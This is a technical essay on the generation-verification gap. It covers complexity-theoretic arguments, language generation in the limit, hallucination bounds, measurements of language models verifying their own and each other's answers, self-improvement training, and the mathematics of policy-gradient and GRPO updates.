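Anyone who receives x, y and r can rerun G and compare the result with y, which takes about as long as producing y did. If the two match, y is correct, because G produces only correct outputs. So checking an output of G can be much harder than producing it only if the checker does not have r.

Without r, the checker has to search for it, and could do so by trying all 2ᵐ settings of the m random bits. If P = NP, a faster method would exist, because whether some r leads to y is an NP question. So checking an efficient generator's outputs can be harder than producing them only if P ≠ NP, the same assumption that makes solving SAT harder than checking a solution.

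If the generator uses no randomness, there is nothing to withhold, and a checker who knows the program can rerun it. If a task has only one correct output, such as a list of every member of a finite set, a checker can produce that output and compare. So for producing an answer to be easier than checking one, the task must also have several correct outputs to choose from.

The argument covers only outputs that G can produce. If G writes only programs without loops, its random bits don't help check a halting program with loops that someone else wrote. Wentworth's example is hard for this reason, and would remain hard even if P = NP.

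The argument also fails if G sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that one setting of r in a million leads to a wrong output. A dishonest producer can search for such a setting and submit it with the wrong output, and the checker's rerun will match. If the checker picks r at random instead, the risk stays at one in a million. Rerunning a language model with the same weights and random draws can in principle confirm that the model wrote a text, but not that the text is right.

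### Pseudorandom strings

With semiprimes, the claim that checking is hard rests on the fact that nobody has found a fast method. Pseudorandom generators give a sharper case, because the difficulty follows from their definition. Despite the name, a pseudorandom generator is a deterministic function g. It stretches a random seed of n bits into a longer string, say of 2n bits, that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. More exactly, for every efficient test T, the difference

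| Pr[T accepts g(seed)] − Pr[T accepts a random string] |

shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in n.

Let the task be to produce any string that g can output. The producer picks a seed and runs g. Suppose an efficient checker accepts every correct string. By the definition, it must also accept nearly every random string of 2n bits. Since g has only 2ⁿ seeds, at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings are correct, which is fewer than one in 10³⁸ when n = 128. Almost all the strings the checker accepts are therefore wrong. An efficient checker that rejects nearly all random strings will also reject nearly everything this producer submits.

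The checker can ask the producer for the seed, run g on it, and compare the result with the string. Asking for another string wouldn't help, because it would be just as hard to check. Christiano's strategy therefore works here if the producer explains its output.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions do, so a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

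Learning to produce members of a set can also be easier than learning to recognise them. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) study learners that see random members of an unknown set and must then sample from it almost uniformly. They construct a family of sets for which an efficient learner can do this. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can predict with few mistakes whether each string belongs to an unknown set in this family when an adversary chooses the strings one by one, even if the learner is given the right answer after each guess.

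They also show that learning to produce can be hard even when related tasks are easy. Under a different cryptographic assumption, they construct a family of sets for which an efficient program can find a set that fits any labelled examples, and can sample from any set if given its description. But no efficient learner can sample from an unknown set after seeing only examples of its members.

### Generating from a language without identifying it

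Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) ask in *Language Generation in the Limit* what a learner can achieve from examples alone, with no limit on computing time. A language here is any infinite set of strings. An adversary picks a language K from a list of candidates L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, then presents its strings one at a time, eventually including every one. The learner can test whether a string belongs to a particular candidate, but it doesn't know which candidate is K, and nobody tells it whether its outputs are right.

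A learner identifies a language K in the limit if, after some point, it always names the correct language. It generates from K in the limit if, after some point, every string it outputs belongs to K and has not yet appeared. Mark Gold (1967) and Dana Angluin (1980) showed that identification is impossible for most collections of languages, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable collection.

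One of their examples uses integers instead of strings. Each candidate is a sequence with equal steps that either starts at some number and goes up forever or runs forever in both directions. Suppose the learner has seen 5 and 12. The step must divide 7, so 19, 26, 33 and so on all belong to K, and the learner can safely output them.

The learner still can't identify K. The adversary presents 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "every integer from 0 up". It then adds −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "every integer from −1 up", and so on. If at some stage the learner never makes the next guess, the adversary keeps going up forever and the learner never names the right language. Otherwise K is the set of all integers, and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

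The general method looks for "critical" candidates. A candidate is critical if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. At step t, the learner does the following:

1. It finds the critical languages among the first t candidates.
2. It picks the one furthest down the list.
3. It outputs the first string in that language that has not appeared.

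Any two critical languages are nested, with the later one inside the earlier. K eventually becomes critical and stays critical, because each earlier candidate that does not contain all of K will conflict with some example. Once K is critical and t has passed K's place on the list, the learner picks either K or a language inside K, so its output is valid even though it never determines which of these it has picked.

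This result shows what is possible eventually, but the learner may need a very long time. In a different paper with the same main title, *Language Generation in the Limit*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) find that the learner can need an infeasible number of examples even for regular and context-free languages, two of the simplest standard classes.

Identifying K is slightly different from checking outputs, but Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) connect the two in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detector gets the same kind of examples and must decide whether every output in a model's set G belongs to K. They prove that a detector can eventually do this for a collection of languages exactly when a learner can identify the languages in it. Generation is therefore possible in many cases where this kind of checking is not.

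The difficulty again comes from having to verify a claim about all cases. To judge one string in the limit, the detector can answer "invalid" until the string appears among the examples, which every valid string eventually does. No such rule works for an infinite set of outputs. Karbasi and colleagues also show that detection is always possible if the examples include labelled invalid strings. The detector can then assume that every string in G is valid until one appears labelled "invalid".

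### Invalid outputs from a model that matches its training text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that producing valid text is at least as hard as a certain kind of checking. They divide a finite set of plausible strings into valid strings V and errors E. The training distribution p contains only valid strings, and the trained model's distribution is q. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that q assigns to E.

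They then use the model as a classifier. It accepts a string if q gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Half of the test strings come from p and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. If err_c is the classifier's error rate, then

err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that p and q give to the accepted strings. A small δ is a weak form of calibration.

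The proof starts from the test, which is half valid strings and half errors, so 2 × err_c is the share of training text that the classifier rejects plus the share of all errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| under q, so the share of errors accepted is at most the total probability q gives them. The share of training text rejected is at most δ more than the probability q gives to all rejected strings. Those strings are either errors or valid strings with a probability of at most 1/|E| each, and the valid ones add up to at most |V|/|E|. The accepted and rejected errors have a total probability of err, so adding the two shares gives 2 × err_c ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the bound.

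If a model has no information about a person's birthday, it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the test. Because the classifier accepts no strings, δ is zero. The bound then puts the model's error rate at 1 − 1/364 or more, and the true rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

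Kalai and colleagues extend this to many arbitrary facts. They show that a calibrated model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

They argue that pre-training tends to make δ small. If δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all accepted strings up or down together would improve the model's score on the standard training objective, so training should remove the difference. A model can still avoid the bound by being badly calibrated. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its distribution is very different from that of the training text.

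The bound also applies only to a classifier that uses the model's own probabilities and a fixed threshold, and to errors that are random rather than designed to deceive. A separate verifier with a calculator or a reference book might do much better. Either checker might do worse against an adversary.

### A safe corner or the whole distribution

The two results are compatible because they set different requirements. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner only has to produce new valid strings, so it can keep to a small part of K. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that their definition lets the learner leave out some of the language. After seeing 5 and 12, the learner can output 19, 26, 33 and so on forever, even if K contains every whole number. A model under Kalai and colleagues' bound must roughly match the distribution of the training text, including for facts it has had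 little chance to learn.

A learner that outputs only a small set of safe strings would usually have a large δ under Kalai and colleagues' method, because it puts nearly all of its probability on strings that make up little of the training text. The bound would then allow an error rate of zero.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity and breadth, and their method loses breadth as it continues. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) recounts that they left open whether every method must lose breadth. Later work that Karbasi and colleagues survey found that generating with breadth is harder than generating without requiring it, and in some cases as hard as identification.

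Reinforcement learning changes which of these demands a model faces. A reward for correct answers doesn't require the model to match the training text, so the model can earn it with a narrow range of reliable outputs. Kalai and colleagues reprint measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

### Which side is harder for different tasks

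Recalling a fact doesn't fit neatly into complexity theory, because a model that lacks the fact can't work it out with more computing time. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. With too little training they could do neither, and with enough training the gap usually closed.

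This table compares that case with the others. In the last row, the producer can choose a simple design, while the checker has to judge any design it is given.

| Task | Harder side | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Find a solution to a given problem in NP | Producing, for the hardest problems if P ≠ NP | The solution is its own witness |
| Show that no solution exists | Producing a proof, where a short one exists | Unless NP = coNP, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof to check |
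| Recall a fact | Producing, at intermediate levels of training | Davidson and colleagues' models recognised answers before they could recall them |
| Certify the absence of flaws | Checking, unless the producer supplies a proof | One flaw refutes the claim, but failing to find one does not establish it |

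## The generation-verification gap measured in language models

A language model can serve as both generator and verifier if researchers ask it for answers and then ask it to judge them. The GV-gap measures how much the judging helps. In Song and colleagues' notation, J(f) is the average quality of generator f's outputs, or its accuracy if right answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0. A verifier g scores each output, and a rule turns the scores into weights. Multiplying each output's probability by its weight, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives "f reweighted by g". The gap is

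gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

In their example, a generator answers a question about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Three of its five answers are right, so its accuracy is 60%. The verifier accepts two right answers and a wrong one. Keeping only those three raises accuracy to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. The gap is smaller if rejected answers are given less weight instead of being discarded. With a weight of e (about 2.7) for accepted answers and 1 for rejected ones, accuracy rises to 63.4%, a gap of 3.4 points.

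The relative gap divides the improvement on each prompt by the room left for it, then averages over prompts:

relative gap = average of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

In the example, this is 6.7 / 40, or about 17%. A rise from 98% to 99% gives a relative gap of 50%, while a rise from 40% to 41% gives less than 2%.

If the verifier accepts a fraction *a* of the right answers and a fraction *b* of the wrong ones, keeping only the answers it accepts multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *a*/*b*. The babysitting verifier accepts 2/3 of the right answers and 1/2 of the wrong ones, so the odds go from 3:2 to 2:1. The gap is positive whenever *a* is larger than *b* and the generator produces both right and wrong answers.

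### Small and large models as judges

Song and colleagues measured the gap in three families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and 01.AI's Yi. They used base models, which have had no post-training, sampled 128 answers per prompt and collected one verdict on each. They tried several ways of asking for a verdict. In the multiple-choice method, the score is the probability the model assigns to the word "Correct". In the chain-of-thought methods, the model writes out its reasoning before giving either a yes or no or a score from 1 to 10. They also ran knockout tournaments in which the model compared answers in pairs.

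On GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems), nearly all of these methods gave the smallest models no gain, although those models got some answers right. The multiple-choice method was erratic even in some medium-sized models, while chain-of-thought verdicts gave medium and large models a consistent gain. With chain-of-thought scores, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pre-training. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because better models have less room to improve.

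When a model verifies its own answers, changing the model changes both the generator and the verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also had models judge each other's answers. This table gives the resulting gaps on GSM8K, in percentage points, for Qwen-2 models with chain-of-thought scores. Model sizes are in billions (B) of parameters, or weights.

| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
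|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The gap grows with the verifier's size and generally shrinks as the generator gets larger. The 72B model adds 21.6 points when it filters the smallest model's answers, but only 2.3 when it filters its own. A larger generator makes fewer mistakes, and Song and colleagues argue that its mistakes are harder to detect. Filtering the 72B model's answers with the smallest verifier makes the results worse, so that verifier must be favouring incorrect answers.

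### Recalling facts and checking sudokus

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, filtering barely improved accuracy. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of the questions correctly, but its gap, like those of the smaller Qwen-2 models, was below one point. Song and colleagues suggest that judging an answer to a factual question takes the same knowledge as giving one.

This seems to conflict with the results of Davidson and colleagues, whose models learned to recognise invented facts before they could recall them. Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real facts, including old basketball scores. For games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score half of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time when shown it, and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If it judged its own answers equally well, keeping only those it accepted would raise accuracy from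 50% to about 87% among the answers kept.

A model probably would not judge its own wrong scores as well as it judges false scores supplied by researchers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores themselves, whereas Song and colleagues' models had to judge their own mistakes. A model that writes a wrong score has already given it a fairly high probability, and the same faulty association may lead it to accept the score. A model can therefore be better at recognizing correct scores than at recalling them, yet still not benefit from filtering its own answers.

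Sudoku should be a much better case for filtering, since generalised sudoku is NP-hard to solve but easy to check. Song and colleagues gave the models 288 puzzles on 4 × 4 grids, each with one solution:

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The 72B model nearly tripled its accuracy, while the others gained nothing, even though the 7B model did produce correct grids. If the puzzles were equally hard for it, 128 samples would include at least one correct grid about 93% of the time, and a simple program making the 52 looks described earlier could have picked it out. The puzzles surely vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 2%.

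These formal results don't guarantee that a particular model will run the checking algorithm when asked for a verdict. The rules of sudoku are simple, but applying them to a grid written as text takes many accurate comparisons, and one slip can change the verdict. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pre-training data included examples of checking mathematics but few of checking sudokus. This would explain why small models could filter word problems but not sudokus, although Song and colleagues offer it only as a post hoc hypothesis.

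Even a perfect verifier can improve on a generator only when the generator's answers include both right and wrong ones. The measured gap therefore depends on the generator's mistakes as well as the verifier's accuracy, while the formal gap depends on neither.

### Repeating the process

A positive gap can also be used for training. The model generates answers, filters them using its own evaluations, and trains on those that remain. If the trained model closely matches the filtered distribution, its accuracy rises by about the size of the gap, and the process can be repeated.

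Song and colleagues did this with Qwen-1.5 models from 7B to 72B on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. It disappeared after one round when the verdicts were multiple-choice. Pass@k rose from round to round for small k but fell for large k. The model's most common answers became more accurate, but it lost some rare correct ones, possibly because it could not identify them as correct and so filtered them out.

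They also found that the gain in accuracy after training can overstate what the verifier contributed. Their 7B and 14B models improved by more than the gap in the first round because training also taught them to format answers as the test required. They therefore measure the gap before training instead of relying on the gain in accuracy.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to describe the whole process with two equations. They measure ability by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to its own responses, so lower is better. Let Uₛ be the uncertainty of an ordinary response (the solver), Uᵥ the uncertainty of a response that the model has selected from several (the verifier), and G = Uₛ − Uᵥ the gap. Then

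dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b) and dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b)

where t counts rounds of training, and k and b are constants fitted to the data. They assume that α is larger than β, so the solver improves faster and the gap shrinks. Both uncertainties then approach a limit exponentially, with most of the improvement coming early.

Suppose the solver starts at 50 and the verifier at 30, with b = 0. If the verifier never improves, the solver falls to 30 and stops. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, both end at 10. If b is positive, progress stops while some gap remains.

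The curves explained over 90% of the variation in the uncertainties over ten rounds with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model whose accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30% to 45%. But many gradually flattening curves would fit ten points well. The method also picks the least uncertain response among those that pass a score threshold, which would usually make the verifier's uncertainty lower than the solver's even if the scores were meaningless.

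Taken literally, the equations also have the odd implication that, of two models with equally good verifiers, the one that starts out worse at solving ends up better. If the solver in the example started at 40 instead of 50, with the same verifier and constants, it would end at 20 instead of 10. The equations are a convenient description of slowing progress, but they are weak evidence about its cause.

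*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) also finds diminishing returns when a model is trained on its own verified outputs, in a domain where verification is free. Pass@8 rose in both rounds, but the second round's gain was about a quarter of the first on an easier set of problems and about half on a harder one. The second gain was smaller in all four independent training runs.

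*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) finds that a model needs a minimum level of ability to benefit. A 1B version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, often rejected correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones. A 4B model improved itself on logic puzzles with two or three characters, but could not give itself useful feedback on puzzles with six to eight. Models of 12B or more came closer to the results of training with correct verdicts. The paper notes that other researchers have improved models as small as 1.5B in this way, so the minimum seems to depend on the task and the model family.

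### Newer models judging their own answers

Song and colleagues' models date from 2023 and 2024, before long written reasoning became standard in training. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models, including some trained to reason at length, on nine benchmarks. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy. This is the GV-gap for a verifier that only accepts or rejects. It predicted well how much accuracy improved when a solver retried, up to ten attempts in total, until the verifier accepted an answer.

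The reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained more. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of the other models'. The test is rough, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything, but it makes the explanation plausible. Checking may already improve a reasoning model's first answer, and the GV-gap does not measure that improvement.

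Models were more useful as judges of answers from other families than of their own. This may be partly because a strong model's own answers leave little room for improvement and contain subtle mistakes, while answers from other families come on average from weaker models. Song and colleagues' 72B model showed the same pattern within one family. But Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, even when verifier and solver came from different families. This supports the idea that similar models share blind spots.

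Logic puzzles, sudoku and mathematics gave larger gains than tests of knowledge, in line with the results on older models. Matrix multiplication gave smaller gains. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shortcut for checking a matrix product, but a program can check whether A × B = C by choosing a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. For n × n matrices, this takes about 3n² multiplications instead of the usual n³, and repeating it with new random vectors quickly makes an undetected error unlikely. A model that checks the product by recomputing it doesn't benefit from this shortcut.

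### Self-correction and the "generative AI paradox"

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to correct their answers without outside feedback. The models struggled, and their revised answers were sometimes worse than the originals. Stechly and colleagues (2024) also described limits on models' ability to verify their own reasoning and planning.

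This is still largely true when a model judges a finished answer. Lu and colleagues' results support this, as do those of Wu and Raghunathan (2026). In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Qwen3-8B made little progress when it repeatedly criticised and revised its own solutions to hard mathematics problems. The scores it gave them kept rising, but their accuracy stayed flat.

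But models can notice some mistakes. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of several open models and let them continue. The models often corrected the errors, sometimes explicitly and sometimes without comment, including models with no special training in long reasoning. A planted error may be easier to notice than one a model made itself. Still, the result suggests that training for long reasoning strengthens a tendency to self-correct that models already had.

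In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West and colleagues argue that models may not understand what they can create. Some newer results fit this claim. Davidson and colleagues taught models an invented fact and then trained them on a changed version of it. The models stopped producing the old answer, but when asked about it, they still accepted both the old answer and the new one. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 made a similar mistake with music charts. They were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

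Other results go against the paradox. In the same study, recognition came before recall and also survived further training on unrelated facts better. Lu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were also somewhat better at judging answers from other model families. The paradox therefore applies to some tasks, and perhaps to models judging their own answers, but not to language models in general. Lu and colleagues tested open models of up to 72B parameters, so it is less clear how well the largest commercial models judge their own reasoning.

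### Combining weak verifiers

If a model judges its own answers unreliably, combining several of its judgments may help. When Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed all three of their scoring methods, the gap for Qwen-2 72B on GSM8K was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single method.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) goes much further with Weaver, a system that combines verdicts from up to 33 reward models and language models. The paper defines the gap differently, as pass@K minus the accuracy of the answer the verifier picks from the same K samples. A large gap in this sense means the verifier is missing correct answers, whereas a large GV-gap means it is helping to find them.

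Weaver converts each verifier's score into a yes or a no and gives more weight to reliable verifiers. Suppose one verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while another accepts 60% and 50%. If they make their mistakes independently, a yes from the first multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 3, and a no from the second multiplies them by 0.8. An answer that started with even odds is then about 71% likely to be right, although a simple vote would be tied.

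The difficulty is estimating how reliable each verifier is without knowing the right answers. Weaver does this mainly from how often each pair of verifiers agrees, and uses a small labelled sample, about 1% of the data, to estimate what share of answers are right. The calculation assumes that verifiers make independent mistakes, which is false when models tend to make the same ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the diminishing benefit of adding verifiers to shared errors on hard questions.

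They drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. These are the average accuracies:

| Way of choosing an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Ask the model to verify its own answers | 68.2% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier (pass@100) | 91.9% |

The figure for self-verification is the average of the four published scores, although the paper reports 66.9%. By either figure, self-verification was no better than taking the first answer. Weaver's remaining gap, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues define it, was only 4.2 points. However, three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers among the 100 are probably lucky guesses, and Pass@100 overstates how many questions the model can solve by sound reasoning.

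### Training a better verifier

Wu and Raghunathan improved a single verifier instead. A model that cannot find the flaw in a solution can often find it when given a correct solution for comparison. They used a copy of Qwen3-8B with access to correct solutions as a teacher, and trained a second copy without that access to give the same feedback. They also rewarded the second copy for correct verdicts.

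Qwen3-8B revised its answers to mathematics problems that it solved less than 20% of the time, using up to 20 rounds of criticism from the trained verifier. It then solved 27.4% of these problems, compared with 20.6% when an untrained copy gave the feedback. On a harder set, where it had failed all 32 initial attempts at every problem, it solved 5.5%. The effect was larger on the hardest science questions, where accuracy rose from 1.5% to 21.0% with the trained verifier but reached only 2.1% with untrained self-verification.

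Some of this improvement came from better explanations, not just better verdicts. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verdicts with perfectly accurate ones but kept the comments, the untrained model's comments still helped more than a bare statement that the solution seemed incorrect. The trained verifier's comments added another 3.2 points. The GV-gap leaves out this benefit because it only measures the improvement from using a verifier to choose among existing answers.

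They then trained the generator with the verifier's feedback, rewarding it when its final answer was correct. Its accuracy on the first attempt, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier set, while the same amount of additional ordinary RLVR did not improve it. Most of the improvement on first attempts remained when the model gave its own feedback and never saw a correct solution. The reward still came from known answers, so the model was not improving on its own judgement alone.

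## How a reward changes the probability of a model's outputs

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to raise its average reward. For a fixed prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives output y, and r(y) the reward for that output. The average reward is

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over every possible output. Training raises J by taking small steps along its gradient ∇J, the direction in which a change to the weights raises J fastest.

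### The policy gradient

The rewards don't depend on the weights, so ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y). This sum has far too many terms to compute. However, the gradient of log π(y) is ∇π(y)/π(y), so we can replace ∇π(y) with π(y) ∇log π(y):

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the model, so a developer can estimate it by sampling. This formula is called the policy gradient (a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, which here is the model). To use it, the training procedure samples outputs, finds the change to the weights that would make each one more probable, multiplies that change by the output's reward, and averages the results. The verifier can be any program, because the formula uses only its score.

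Only outputs that the model samples contribute to the gradient estimate. So if right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the estimate is zero until the model samples a right answer.

Subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero and the constant cancels out. Developers usually subtract an estimate of the average reward. This makes the estimated gradient less noisy, and sampled outputs with below-average rewards become less probable.

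### One step of GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method, estimates the average reward with a second network about as large as the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same prompt. One step works as follows:

1. The model samples a group of outputs for the prompt.
2. The verifier scores each output.
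3. The procedure subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. It adjusts the weights to make outputs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Every token in an output gets the same advantage.

Suppose two of eight outputs are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

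If all eight are wrong, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. The same happens if all eight are right. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the reward then contributes nothing to the update. A group of eight contains both right and wrong outputs with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

where p is the model's chance of success on one attempt. This is 94% for p = 0.3, but only 0.8% for p = 0.001, or about one group in 125. Very easy prompts also teach little, since a model that is right 99% of the time gives a mixed group only 8% of the time.

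Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a larger advantage. A lone success among eight outputs has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.73 for each success when there are two. But this doesn't make up for how rarely successes occur. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a fixed group size, GRPO's average update still shrinks in proportion to p as p approaches zero.

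### A model with two possible outputs

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible outputs, a right one with score z and a wrong one with score 0. The softmax gives the right one a probability of

p = exp(z) / (exp(z) + 1)

The average reward is p, and its derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p). This derivative is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.001, so training barely changes the model.

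Each step raises z by p(1 − p) times the step size, and p changes by p(1 − p) times the change in z. While p is small, it therefore grows at a rate of about p². Solving dp/dt = p² from a starting probability p₀ gives

p = 1 / (1/p₀ − t)

so reaching one half takes a time of about 1/p₀. With a step size of 1 and p₀ = 0.001, that is about 1,000 steps. After the first 500, p has only doubled to 0.002, and most of the rise comes at the very end.

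This calculation uses the exact gradient. Sampling gives the same gradient on average, but the estimate is zero for long stretches, with an occasional jump. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) shows that the problem isn't limited to models with two outputs. For language models in general, under mild conditions, the gradient approaches zero as one kind of outcome takes nearly all the probability.

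With more than two outputs, training can also go the wrong way for a while. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show that if each output has its own score, the gradient for output a is

π(a) × (r(a) − average reward)

In an example from *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026), three outputs have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The average reward is about 0.15, so the second-best output's score at first rises more than four times as fast as the best one's. The second-best output gains most of the probability, which then shifts to the best one only slowly because their rewards are so close. Mei and Osband report that this escape from the second-best output takes over 7,000 steps, even with exact gradients. Training converges quickly if the best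 output instead starts at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01.

Mei and Osband propose a different update that gives less weight to penalties on rare outputs. In this example, where bad outputs help keep a mediocre one probable, their update moves away from the mediocre output much faster. With only two outputs, though, it still changes the right one's score at a rate proportional to p.

The same formula favours common solutions over rare ones. If a prompt has two right answers and one is 100 times as probable as the other, the more probable answer's score rises 100 times as fast. Training can therefore make a model more accurate while concentrating its outputs on the solutions that were already common.

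A rare output can still become likely. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes a proof that, in a simplified setting, exact softmax policy gradients eventually reach the best policy, but notes that this can take far too long when the best action starts with a probability close to zero.

### What the objective permits

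Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. If π₀(y) is the base model's probability for output y, the objective becomes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

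π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term is fixed and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*.

If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, this optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). Raising the probability of a right answer from one in a billion to one half requires multiplying its odds by about a billion, so 1/β must be about 20.7, the natural logarithm of a billion, and β about 0.048.

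This is a realistic value. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, which under this simple objective would raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion answer to about 99%. Its actual objective differs somewhat, because GRPO rescales the rewards and averages the penalty over tokens. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, note that recent work on reasoning often uses a very small penalty or none at all. Without a penalty, any distribution that always earns the full reward is optimal, however improbable its outputs were under the base model.

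The optimum also multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so the ratio between the probabilities of a rare solution and a common one doesn't change. Training tends to concentrate probability on common solutions because of the steps it takes, not because of this objective.

So the objective allows rare outputs to become common, but sampling usually misses them. A model that samples in groups of eight produces a one-in-a-billion output on average once every 125 million groups. Until the model samples that output, the estimated gradient is the same whether or not the verifier would have rewarded it.

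### Punishing wrong outputs

An output can gain probability even if the model never samples it. For example, when training penalizes other outputs, the probability they lose shifts to the remaining ones, because probabilities must sum to one.

The three-token example from earlier had probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. Suppose the model samples the first token and receives a reward of −1. One policy-gradient step with a step size of 1 lowers the first token's probability to 0.847 and raises the others to 0.146 and 0.0065. The second token gets about 98% of the probability the first one lost. Zhu and colleagues derive the general rule that punishing a token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities.

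Punishing a wrong answer therefore works well if the right answer is the model's second or third choice, but does little if the right answer is one of millions of equally unlikely candidates. For a model that fills in the small sudoku at random, ruling out one wrong grid leaves nearly 16.8 million others.

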